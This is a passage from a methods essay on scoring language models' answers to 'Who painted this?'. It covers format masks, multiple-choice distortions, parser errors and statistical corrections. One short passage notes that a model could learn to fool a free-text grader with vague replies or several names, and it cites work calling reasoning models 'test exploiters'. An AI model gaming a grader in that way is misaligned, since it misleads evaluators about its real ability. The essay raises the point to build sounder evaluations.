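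The proof also keeps the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't contradict the losses that Lee and colleagues measured when their masks covered the reasoning too. Nguyen and colleagues find no general rule for that case. Forcing replies to begin with "Let's think step by step" mostly helped in their tests, but it lowered one Qwen model's score on competition problems by 6.6 points.

Their experiments on the last-letter task compare a mask that enforces only the format with one that also restricts the answer. When models reasoned freely and then gave the answer in JSON, the format mask did not lower accuracy for any of the ten models, and it changed accuracy by 1.2 points or less for nine of them. Also requiring exactly four letters had a much larger effect, raising Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one reply, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", which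 the four-letter rule changed to "oyaa". For paintings, the equivalent rule would be a list of permitted artists' names.

### The proof applied to Monet

Suppose a vision-language model is about to name the painter of *La Grenouillère*, and the software permits only full names. The model gives the opening "Monet" a probability of 0.60, "Claude" 0.05 and "Edouard" 0.10. The other 0.25 goes to openings such as "This" or "Probably", which the software also blocks. For simplicity, "Claude" always continues with "Monet" and "Edouard" with "Manet". The numbers are invented.

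| Answer | Without mask | With mask | Exact match with "Claude Monet" | Surname accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 0.60 | 0 | wrong | right |
| Claude Monet | 0.05 | 0.33 | right | right |
| Edouard Manet | 0.10 | 0.67 | wrong | wrong |
| Anything else | 0.25 | 0 | wrong | wrong |

The permitted openings have a total probability of 0.15, so Claude Monet gets 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33 and Edouard Manet gets 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67. Exact-match accuracy rises from 0.05 to 0.33, as the proof shows it must. But if surnames also count as correct, accuracy falls from 0.65 to 0.33. If the model always picks the most likely token, the required format changes its answer from "Monet" to "Edouard Manet".

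The mask does this because it only compares strings with a format. It has no information linking "Monet" to "Claude Monet", so it can't transfer the probability of one to the other. It rescales the probabilities of the remaining answers, which were 0.05 for Monet's full name and 0.10 for Manet's. Methods that correct the distortion in the binary-digit example would not help, because these are the model's own probabilities.

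Permitting every correct form of the name does help. Each form then keeps at least its old probability, so their total can't fall, and the proof extends to a scorer that accepts aliases. If the format in this example also permits surnames, accuracy under a scorer that accepts them rises from 0.65 to 0.65 / 0.75 = 0.87. A simpler solution is to enforce the structure of the record but allow any text in the artist field, then match the name using an alias table. This also preserves hedges and refusals, which a list of permitted names would remove.

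The example is deliberately extreme, since a model that strongly favours "Monet" would probably also prefer "Claude" to "Edouard". But Nguyen and colleagues ran a real test with the same structure on film reviews. They told models to answer "Positive" or "Negative", then applied a mask that blocked both words and permitted only substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points across the four models, with the largest drop from 92.6% to 83.4%. A mask that permitted the original two words barely changed accuracy.

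Nguyen and colleagues find this encouraging for filtering prohibited content, since the models kept most of their accuracy. But in a test of knowledge, losing up to nine points because of word choice is a serious error. *GrammarRL* (2026) offers indirect evidence that such mismatches are common. Training models to fit their grammars raised their results under a mask by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks with structured answers.

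### Does recall suffer as reasoning does?

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and logic, where a model has to work through several steps. Even there, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, 2026) found that format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios, all of them reasoning tasks. Naming a painter usually takes fewer steps, so there are fewer for a format to disrupt. Lee and colleagues also expect that simpler tasks may show smaller effects.

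The medical test in Tam and colleagues' study is closer to naming a painter, because the model has to pick one of 49 diseases for a patient's profile. All five main models scored higher when the prompt asked for JSON than in free text. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text, 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode narrows the possible answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because valid JSON can contain any disease name. The models may have diagnosed more accurately or written the diagnosis in a form that was easier to score.

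Results are less consistent on tests that mix knowledge with reasoning. On the graduate-level science questions, Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in only 7 of 48 comparisons. Fan tested 100 questions each in law and physics, and the long JSON schema raised Haiku's score by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics. Fan suggests that going through the options one by one helps in law, while physics needs a continuous derivation. Attributing a painting from its style could resemble either task, depending on whether the model recognises the picture at once or has to compare candidates.

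A model can also fail to write down a fact it has learned. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning lowered exact-match accuracy on open trivia questions from 63.1% to 43.8%, although multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts barely changed. The first token of the right answer stayed near the top of the model's ranking. Exact match may exaggerate the loss if fine-tuning changed how the model words its answers. Fine-tuning caused the drop, not a required format, so the study shows only that recall can depend on how it is tested.

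None of these studies asked a model to name a painter with and without a required format. A simple experiment would be to show a model the same pictures and ask for the artist in free text, in JSON on request, and in enforced JSON with an open artist field. The same method should be used to score all three sets of replies, with separate scores for the name and the format. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of facts in list form, does this by searching the unparsed reply for each expected item and scoring the format separately. A reply that names Monet in broken JSON would then get credit for the name but not for the format. A fourth run that permits only full names would show how often the Monet problem occurs.

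## What behaviour disappears when the answers are listed in advance?

A list of options removes every answer the researcher didn't think of, along with the model's hedges, reasons and refusals. It also shows the model the right name, so the model can score a point by choosing a letter when its free-text answer would not have scored.

### Five replies and five letters

Suppose a researcher shows *La Grenouillère* to five models and asks "Who painted this?" The researcher then shows them the picture again with four options (A. Claude Monet, B. Pierre-Auguste Renoir, C. Alfred Sisley, D. Camille Pissarro) and accepts only a letter. The models' replies and letter choices are invented.

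| Behaviour | Open reply | Letter | Score for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong painter of the model's own choosing | "Gustave Caillebotte" | B | wrong |
| Two candidates with reasons | "The broken strokes on the water suggest Monet, but the figures could be Renoir's" | A | right |
| A qualified attribution | "By a follower of Monet, not Monet himself" | A | right |
| A statement of doubt | "Monet, though I'm only about 60% sure" | A | right |
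| An abstention | "I can't tell who painted this" | C | wrong |

The five models score 60% on the multiple-choice version, but only one of their open replies settles on Monet. Three models chose A (Monet), including one whose open reply had denied that Monet painted the picture. Another chose B (Renoir), which looks like a confusion of Monet with Renoir, but that model's open reply pointed to Caillebotte.

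Two more options, "another painter" and "can't tell", would cover the Caillebotte reply and the abstention, although the name Caillebotte would still be lost. Models don't always choose such an option, even when it is correct. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) replaced the right answer to some questions with "No other option is correct". A DeepSeek R1 model with 70 billion parameters chose that option for 58% of those questions and a wrong answer from the list for the other 42%.

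### Guessing and elimination

Let p be the share of paintings for which a model knows the painter. If it guesses blindly among k options for the rest, its expected accuracy is

A = p + (1 − p) / k

With p = 0.40 and four options, A is 0.55. The usual correction is the rescaling that Fu and colleagues used for yes-or-no answers, extended to k options:

(A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k) = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40

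The correction recovers p only if the model guesses at random among all four names. A model that can't name the painter may still be able to rule out Hans Memling and Katsushika Hokusai. If it can always rule out two of the four names, it guesses between the other two and scores 0.40 + 0.60/2 = 0.70, which the correction turns into 0.60. The extra 20 points come from recognising periods and styles rather than the painter.

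Raman and colleagues measure this surplus by comparing accuracy with options (A_MC) and without them (A_FT):

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

E is 0 for the blind guesser and 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 for the model that eliminates two names. One study tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, mostly of science, mathematics and general knowledge. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before they reasoned. Working out an answer and then picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

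The gap of 30 to 40 points may be overstated. A program scored the open answers and required numbers to be correct to whatever precision the model gave, so it may have rejected some correct answers. That can't happen when the model answers with a letter.

How well multiple-choice scores reflected models' open performance depended heavily on when the models saw the options. The scores remained a good guide if the models finished reasoning first. This is harder to arrange with models that always reason, because they start reasoning again once they see the list.

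### Clues in the list itself

A model can pick the right option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this from the options alone, then tested it on questions not used in training. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. On the image-based MMMU-Pro, it scored 51% without the image or the question. In one example the right option is much longer than the others, and in another it is the only number without a unit.

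Training made these clues easier to find; without it, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. The experiment shows how much information the options contain, but Chandak and colleagues note that a model that also sees the question may not use it. Painters' names offer fewer clues than sentences do, but a careless list could still give away the answer. If the right answers are all famous and the wrong ones are obscure names from a database, a model could score well by picking the famous name. A test could mostly prevent this by drawing every wrong option from the same 128 painters and using each painter as a wrong option about as often as he or she is the right answer.

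Models can also get help from the position and labels of the answers. To isolate this effect, *ABCD* used 1,000 meaningless questions made of random words, each with four random answers, one of them arbitrarily marked correct. Nobody can know the answers, so accuracy should be about 25%. The prompt also contained five solved examples. When the "correct" answer was in the same position in the examples and the test question, some of the 13 models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. In the original random order, all of them scored about 25%, which shows that the models were mostly copying the pattern in the examples.

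The proposed remedy is to put a dash instead of a letter in front of every option, ask the model for the full text of its answer, and use an embedding model to match that text to the closest option. With this change, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25% on the nonsense questions. On five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy from moving the right answer around fell to about a third of what it had been. The method took roughly 3% more computing time in the one case the researchers timed.

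That average includes a failure on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, where the variance hardly changed overall and rose for six of the models. The results for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are more relevant to ordinary tests because the researchers left the examples in their original order and moved only the test answers. The variance still fell by about half, which suggests that models also have some preference for positions or labels when there is no pattern to copy. Shuffling the painters' names separately for each picture would keep this preference from favouring the right answer, but the preference would still add noise.

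Dashes don't bring back the lost behaviour, however, because the embedding step turns "I can't tell" into a painter, as with LLaVA's "unknown" replies.

### The same questions without the list

Chandak and colleagues' main experiment compares multiple choice with what they call answer matching, where a grader checks an open reply against the reference answer. They began with the hardest questions in MATH, where a program can check the open answers, and compared each method's results for Qwen2.5-7B with the program's. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is similar to Cohen's kappa.

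| Method | Agreement with the checked open answers (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Option with the highest probability, options not shown | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the reply without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the reply to the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the reply to the reference answer | 0.98 |

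For ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the disagreement came from questions that the model got right with options and wrong without them. Judging options separately gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50% against 52%, but the two methods often marked different questions correct.

The comparison is slightly unfair to multiple choice, because the graders read the same replies that the program had checked, while the multiple-choice methods scored new answers to a different task. A π of 0.26 therefore means that a correct letter is weak evidence of whether this model could have named the painter itself, which is what the test is meant to measure. It doesn't mean that anyone misread a letter.

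No program can check free-text answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions, so two of the researchers graded replies from four models by hand. Recent language models, when given the reference answer, agreed with the two researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. More than half of the questions had to be removed before grading because they made no sense without their options or had several right answers. "Who painted this?" makes sense without options, so a test of well-documented paintings would lose few questions for these reasons.

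On the GPQA questions that remained, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models when the options were removed, and some rankings changed. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the ranking, while several open-weight models moved down. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 questions about the news to six chatbots, once with five options and once without. It found a similar drop, about 15% for GPT-5, but the ranking stayed the same. The study treats its multiple-choice scores as upper bounds. Because it covered only six models and one day's questions, it is modest evidence that removing the options doesn't change rankings.

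When a model picks a wrong option, its choice can also hide the mistake it actually made. Chandak and colleagues print two replies by Gemma-3 27B to a question about entropy whose correct answer is 0. Asked openly, it answered 2.89. With options, it calculated 2.88, found no such number on the list, and chose 3.2 as the closest. Anyone who saw only the chosen letter would look for reasoning that leads to 3.2, but there is none. A later version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that a chosen wrong option often misrepresents the actual error. For paintings, this would make a table of which artists a model confuses with which unreliable.

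### Forcing text back into the options

Even when a prompt lists the options, models often write sentences, which someone has to map to the list. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Konstanz, compared ways of doing this. People labelled replies to a personality questionnaire, the ARC science questions and MMLU-Pro, using "none" when a reply didn't clearly give one option. A simple rule that counts shared words and returns "none" for a tie was right for 96%, 90% and 74% of the replies, respectively. It beat the four main classifiers that the team had trained on all three sets.

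The "none" category, which held 10%, 3% and 22% of the replies, may contain much of what interests a researcher. It includes refusals, double answers and paraphrases. One questionnaire reply says its speaker is "rarely, if ever, unable" to achieve her goals. A reader might well translate this as "never or seldom", but the labelling rules put it under "none" because it doesn't use the listed words.

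The prompts also affected how many "none" replies there were. For the questionnaire and ARC, they told models to choose the option "closest to being correct" if none was right, but the MMLU-Pro prompt had no such instruction. Gemini 3 Pro gave no "none" replies on the first two sets and 36% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro's questions were also harder and the replies longer, so the instruction may not be the whole cause, but a model that follows it hides the fact that its own answer is missing from the options.

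### When there is no right answer

Listing possible answers to a question about a favourite artist or a political opinion can change the response that the researcher wants to study, though it can't inflate a score because such a question has no reference answer.

Even a limit on answer length can make behaviour disappear. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories in a single word, usually eight times per model. For painters, 59% of the answers were Picasso. Without the word limit, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh, probably because "Picasso" fits in one word and "Van Gogh" doesn't. In most other categories, the most common answer stayed the same. Oak, for example, made up 94% of one-word answers for trees and 95% of free ones. Parikh found the exceptions among categories whose answers are names, such as painters. The word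 limit also changed which models gave the most unusual answers, with a rank correlation of only 0.58 between the two formats.

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found a comparable effect in simulated shopping. Price affected models' choice of Pampers nappies more strongly when they had to answer in one word than when they replied freely. The study doesn't say which version is closer to real shoppers, but it warns researchers not to impose such a limit just for convenience.

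The loss is clearest in opinion surveys. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that used the test on language models, 10 pressed the models to pick an option. Without that pressure, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none about a quarter of the time.

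Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model said that it could not hold or express an opinion. Sixty-three replies argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to answer. Most of the replies therefore did address the statement, but not with an answer the test allowed. The researchers object to reading a forced answer as the model's underlying view, and they are right, because an answer that a model gives only when pressed is partly a result of the pressing.

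These are old models, and newer evidence is mixed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked language models whether one business model was better than another, and had them answer with yes or no, a five-point rating and a probability. GPT-4o mini almost always chose no over yes, but its ratings and probabilities leaned towards yes, while o4-mini was fairly consistent. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found that simulated survey answers bunched around certain values when models chose from 0, 10, 20 and so on, and spread more smoothly when they could give any number up to 100. Both versions underestimated the human average.

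*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios, either choosing one of three ways to handle emotions or rating all three. The links between personality and strategy were largely the same in both formats, which suggests that choosing versus rating made little difference. But both formats list the strategies in advance, so the study can't show what the characters would have done without a list. A short review in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that forced choice changes models' answers but that researchers disagree about the direction.

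A closed survey can avoid some of this loss. The prompts in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, forbid any explanation, but the rating-scale prompt includes a code for "don't know". The multiple-choice prompt adds no such option, so a model can answer "don't know" only if the original survey offered it.

### Where a list is the better test

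A list does have advantages. Every model answers the same question in the same form, blind guessing has a known success rate, and two researchers who score the same letters will get the same total. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue for improving multiple-choice tests with methods from education instead of giving them up. Chandak and colleagues also see a continuing use for them. A model could learn to fool a grader of free-text answers by giving vague replies or several names, and a high free-text score beside a poor multiple-choice score would be a reason to suspect this.

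Multiple choice may not be cheaper to run than free-text answers. Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with the grader included. Models wrote longer replies when they had options, often solving the problem first and then going through the list when their answer wasn't on it. A prompt that allows only a letter would avoid that expense, at least with models that don't reason before answering.

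Listing the answers is also appropriate when the real task provides a list. If a museum's software suggests four painters and a model must choose among them, eliminating three is a good way to do the job. Such uses seem to be a minority. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice.

Researchers who want comparable categories can also ask an open question and sort the replies afterwards. One method in *Survey Response Generation* (2025) does this with a second prompt, which asks whether the reply favours exactly one of the listed options and, if so, which. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) lets models write freely about political statements and uses a classifier to detect which side they take. With paintings, a researcher could store the model's open reply before showing it the four names and recording the letter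 it picks.

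## How far can parsing errors move a result, and how can they be corrected?

A parser that scores almost nine in ten replies correctly can still rank the worse of two models first. Researchers can correct for this by checking a sample of each model's replies by hand, but the size of that sample limits the precision of the corrected score.

### Two models, one parser

Let p be a model's true accuracy, the share of its replies that a careful human reader would mark correct. Let s be the share of correct replies that the parser accepts, and f the share of wrong replies that it accepts. Then:

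measured accuracy = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first term counts the correct answers that the parser recognises, and the second counts the wrong answers that it accepts. "Parser" here means the whole scoring program, including the alias table and any model grader. A reply that names nobody counts as wrong.

Suppose the parser accepts 2% of the wrong answers from each of two models. Model A always ends its reply with a painter's full name. Model B names the right painter more often, but it gives only surnames or writes whole paragraphs, so the parser rejects 15% of its correct answers.

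| Model | p | s | f | Calculation | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.686 + 0.006 | 69.2% |
| B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.6375 + 0.005 | 64.3% |

Model B is five points better than Model A and measures about five points worse.

False rejections and false acceptances cancel out when the true accuracy p equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is about 12% for Model B. Its measured score is too low above that accuracy and too high below it. If Model B correctly named the painters of only 1% of a set of obscure pictures, its measured score would be 2.8%, mostly from false acceptances.

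Shifts much larger than five points still occur with recent models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists read answers that automatic graders had rejected. On the PHYBench benchmark, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. The grader had marked GPT-5.6 Sol wrong on 56 of the audited questions. The physicists attributed 40 of these failures to the grader, 13 to faulty questions or reference answers, and 3 to the model. With a new grader and without the faulty questions, the model's score rose from 26.5%, the lowest of three models, to 90.2%, the highest.

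The new ranking is less certain than the rise. The physicists looked for faulty questions only among those that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, so removing them may have favoured that model. They also read only rejected answers, which can show that s is low but provide no information about f.

### Working back to the true accuracy

Anyone who knows s and f can solve the formula for p:

p = (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f)

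For Model A this gives (0.692 − 0.02) / 0.96 = 0.70, and for Model B (0.6425 − 0.02) / 0.83 = 0.75. These match the true values, and Model B is ahead again.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. An earlier validation study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive for 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 people.

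In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to model graders. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, with GPT-4.1-mini predicting the votes. For each of six models, they used a random tenth of the votes to estimate the grader's error rates and corrected its verdicts on the rest. The correction reduced the bias for all six. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true result in 95–99% of trials, but averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

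The correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. It can also return impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended products and films exist in a catalogue, had only three labelled examples of one kind for its film data, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. The uncorrected rates remained its main result, which seems right with so few labels.

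### What a hand-checked sample costs

In practice, nobody knows s in advance. Suppose a person reads 200 of Model B's correct replies and finds that the parser accepted 170 of them. The estimate of s is 0.85, with a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025

A one-point error in s moves the corrected accuracy by p / (s − f) = 0.90 points, so Model B's 75% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 95% interval is roughly 70.5% to 79.5%, with its lower end just above Model A's 70%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take more than 1,000 correct replies.

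The checker has to read about 267 replies to find 200 correct ones, since a quarter of Model B's replies are wrong. Those 267 readings alone would put the model's accuracy at 75% with a standard error of 2.7 points, so scoring tens of thousands of other replies automatically has gained very little. For Model A, 200 correct replies leave a standard error of only 0.7 points, because its s is close to 1. It is better to improve a poor parser than to correct its scores. If adding surnames to the alias table raised Model B's s to 0.98, the same 200 replies would leave a standard error of 0.8 points.

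Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared corrected automatic scoring with human scoring alone, using the same number of human labels for each. On Chatbot Arena, all seven graders they tried were too inaccurate for corrected scoring to beat human scoring, but on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Predicting which reply a stranger will prefer is much harder than recognising a painter's name, so a grader of names should usually be accurate enough too.

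### Separate error rates for each model

Estimating s and f once and using them for every model cannot correct the ranking in the example, because both scores then go through the same linear correction and the higher score stays higher. With an average s of 0.915, the corrected scores are 75.1% for Model A and 69.6% for Model B, which widens the gap in the wrong direction from 4.9 to 5.5 points.

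*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using each model's own error rates gave an interval that included the actual difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead because the grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen).

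Failing to detect a difference between two models' error rates isn't enough to justify correcting both with the same rates. On mathematics questions, Fiedler could not rule out that s − f was the same for both models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead. The interval again excluded the true difference.

There is strong reason for a scoring program to treat models differently, since each model tends to write answers in its own way. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a test of simulated survey answers, added parsing rules to its scoring program and recovered 2,179 answers, 2,119 of them from a single Mistral model. Five of the nine models gained no answers.

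Published corrections sometimes assume, without testing it, that error rates measured on one group of comparisons also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether items from two reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. The study took the model's error rates from pairs that included AI reviews and also applied them to pairs of human reviews. It calls this assumption plausible but untested.

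NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and to use the same grader and criteria for every model. Both are sensible, but the same grader can still have different error rates for different models, so the sample has to be large enough for each model, not just for the test as a whole.

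### Getting more from the same labels

Researchers can also correct a score without estimating s and f. Prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few reliable labels with many automatic ones, measures the parser's average error on the checked sample and removes it from the full score:

corrected accuracy = measured accuracy + (h − a)

Here h is the sample's accuracy as scored by the human reader, and a is its accuracy as scored by the parser. In a typical random sample of 400 of Model B's replies, the reader accepts 300 and the parser accepts 257, so the correction adds 43/400, or about 10.8 percentage points.

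A tuned version starts from the human figure, h, and adds a weighted adjustment, λ × (measured accuracy − a). λ is larger when the parser's verdicts follow the human ones closely. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples and an imperfect grader, even the untuned version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. In the paper's test on votes from Chatbot Arena, 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with the tuned method.

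The checker can also choose which replies to read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the automatic scores, and adding further corrections only if they help. For Model B, most of the mistakes are among the rejected replies, so the checker could read 100 accepted and 300 rejected ones. Multiplying the share of correct replies in each group by the size of the group gives:

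p = 0.6425 × 0.992 + 0.3575 × 0.315 = 0.75

This table shows each method's standard error, calculated from the invented error rates, for a test with 39,530 paintings (as in Fu and colleagues' study) and 400 hand-checked replies per model.

| Method | Model A (points) | Model B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-checked random sample alone | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.7 | 1.6 |
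| Tuned version | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 accepted and 300 rejected replies, weighted | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The choice hardly matters for Model A, whose replies are easy to parse. For Model B, choosing the replies by verdict gives the best result and needs only multiplication and addition. The weights are essential, though, because treating those 400 replies as a random sample would give an estimate of 0.51 for s, and the Rogan–Gladen formula would then put Model B's accuracy at about 125%.

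*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the tuned method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in human labels that the automatic labels explain. In the example, the reduction is 91% for Model A and 56% for Model B.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen still has the advantage of remaining unbiased if the checked replies come from an easier or harder test, provided that s and f stay the same. The other methods assume that the checked replies represent those in the test. Even assuming that s and f stay the same is risky for paintings, because obscure painters have shorter alias lists and s may be lower for them. A new set of pictures therefore needs a new sample of checked replies.

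### Three treatments of unreadable replies

If unreadable replies count as wrong, a correct answer that the parser can't read lowers s, and the researcher can correct for this using the hand-checked sample. The correction can't account for unreadable replies that the researcher drops before scoring, because p then describes only the remaining replies.

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) shows how much the handling of unreadable answers can matter. It compared a model's verdicts on 750 items from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, before and after fine-tuning. The original model gave no readable verdict on 281 of the items, while the fine-tuned model always gave one.

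| Treatment | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop unreadable replies | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| Compare only the 469 items that both models answered readably | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Count unreadable replies as wrong | 59.6% | 93.2% |

The original model is slightly ahead under the first treatment and far behind under the last. On the shared items, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. It is clearest to report the unreadable replies separately. The original model gave readable answers 62.5% of the time, and 95.3% of those were correct. The study likewise describes the benefit of fine-tuning as more readable answers with no measurable change in accuracy.

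In another of the study's tests, a strict parser rejected 3,599 replies, but 96.8% of them contained a valid verdict inside a longer text. A looser parser raised overall accuracy from 85.7% to 90.2%. But accuracy on reworded claims that were still true fell from 79.1% to 71.5%, because many of the verdicts the strict parser had rejected were wrong.

Current models usually give few replies that the parser cannot read. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural norms, 17 of 21 models gave none. *AusClinBench* calculates that counting unreadable replies as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. But one model can still produce most of the unreadable replies. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which had models sort documents into sixteen categories, could not read 9 of 38,377 replies from gpt-oss-20b and 2,771 from Mistral 7B. Excluding the unreadable replies raised Mistral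 7B's accuracy by about three points.

Some studies treat unreadable replies differently depending on the measure. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts them as wrong when it measures accuracy, but leaves them out when it measures how often models abstain. This is reasonable, since an unreadable reply isn't an abstention.

For a painter's name, the best course is to try looser patterns on the stored replies, send any that are still unreadable to a grader, then count those that remain unreadable as not correct and publish their number. *ScopeBench* also tried asking the models again, but none of the new replies was readable.

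### A procedure for "Who painted this?"

1. Before the test, collect every accepted name for each painter under one identifier. Decide how to treat shared surnames, hedges and phrases such as "workshop of".
2. Show the picture and ask "Who painted this?" Let the model reason, then have it finish with a line that starts "Final answer:" and contains only a name or "unknown". Set a generous length limit.
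3. Take the text after the last marker, clean it up and look it up in the table of names. If it leads to exactly one painter, compare that painter's identifier with the reference. Record "unknown" as an abstention.
4. Send all other replies to a model grader, with the list of painters but without the picture or the reference answer. The grader copies the words that state the answer and chooses a painter from the list, "another painter" or "no answer". A program checks that the copied words are in the reply.
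5. For each model, pick 100 accepted and 300 other replies at random, and have a person grade them without seeing the parser's verdict or the model's name. Use the weighted formula to correct the accuracy, and estimate s and f with the same weights.
6. Publish the replies, the table of names, the prompts, both the raw and the corrected accuracy, and s and f for each model. Give separate counts of wrong names, abstentions and unreadable replies.

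At ten seconds per name, step 5 takes just over an hour for each model. If it reveals a common mistake, such as a missing spelling, the researcher can fix the program and score every model's replies again. The error rates should then come from a new sample, since the program will do unusually well on the old one.

There is good evidence for letting the model reason before it formats an answer and for matching names through aliases, though most of it comes from mathematics and general trivia. The case for checking each model separately is stronger, because the need for it follows from the formula and the failure appears in Fiedler's data.

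Step 4 has weaker support, because no study has measured how well a grader handles the replies about painters that an alias table leaves unresolved. Names can mislead a grader. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) audited 200 graded answers and found only one error, in which the grader treated two different South African stadiums as the same place. A grader could similarly confuse two painters called Kirchner.

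Hiding the parser's verdict in step 5 is mainly a precaution. People labeling answers for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* could see the grader's verdict on their form, and the sample was too small to show whether this had influenced them.

Whether "Monet, or possibly Renoir" deserves credit depends on what the score is for. The split between 100 accepted and 300 other replies suits a parser that mostly errs by rejecting correct answers. Reading 20 or 30 replies of each kind first would show whether the parser does err this way.
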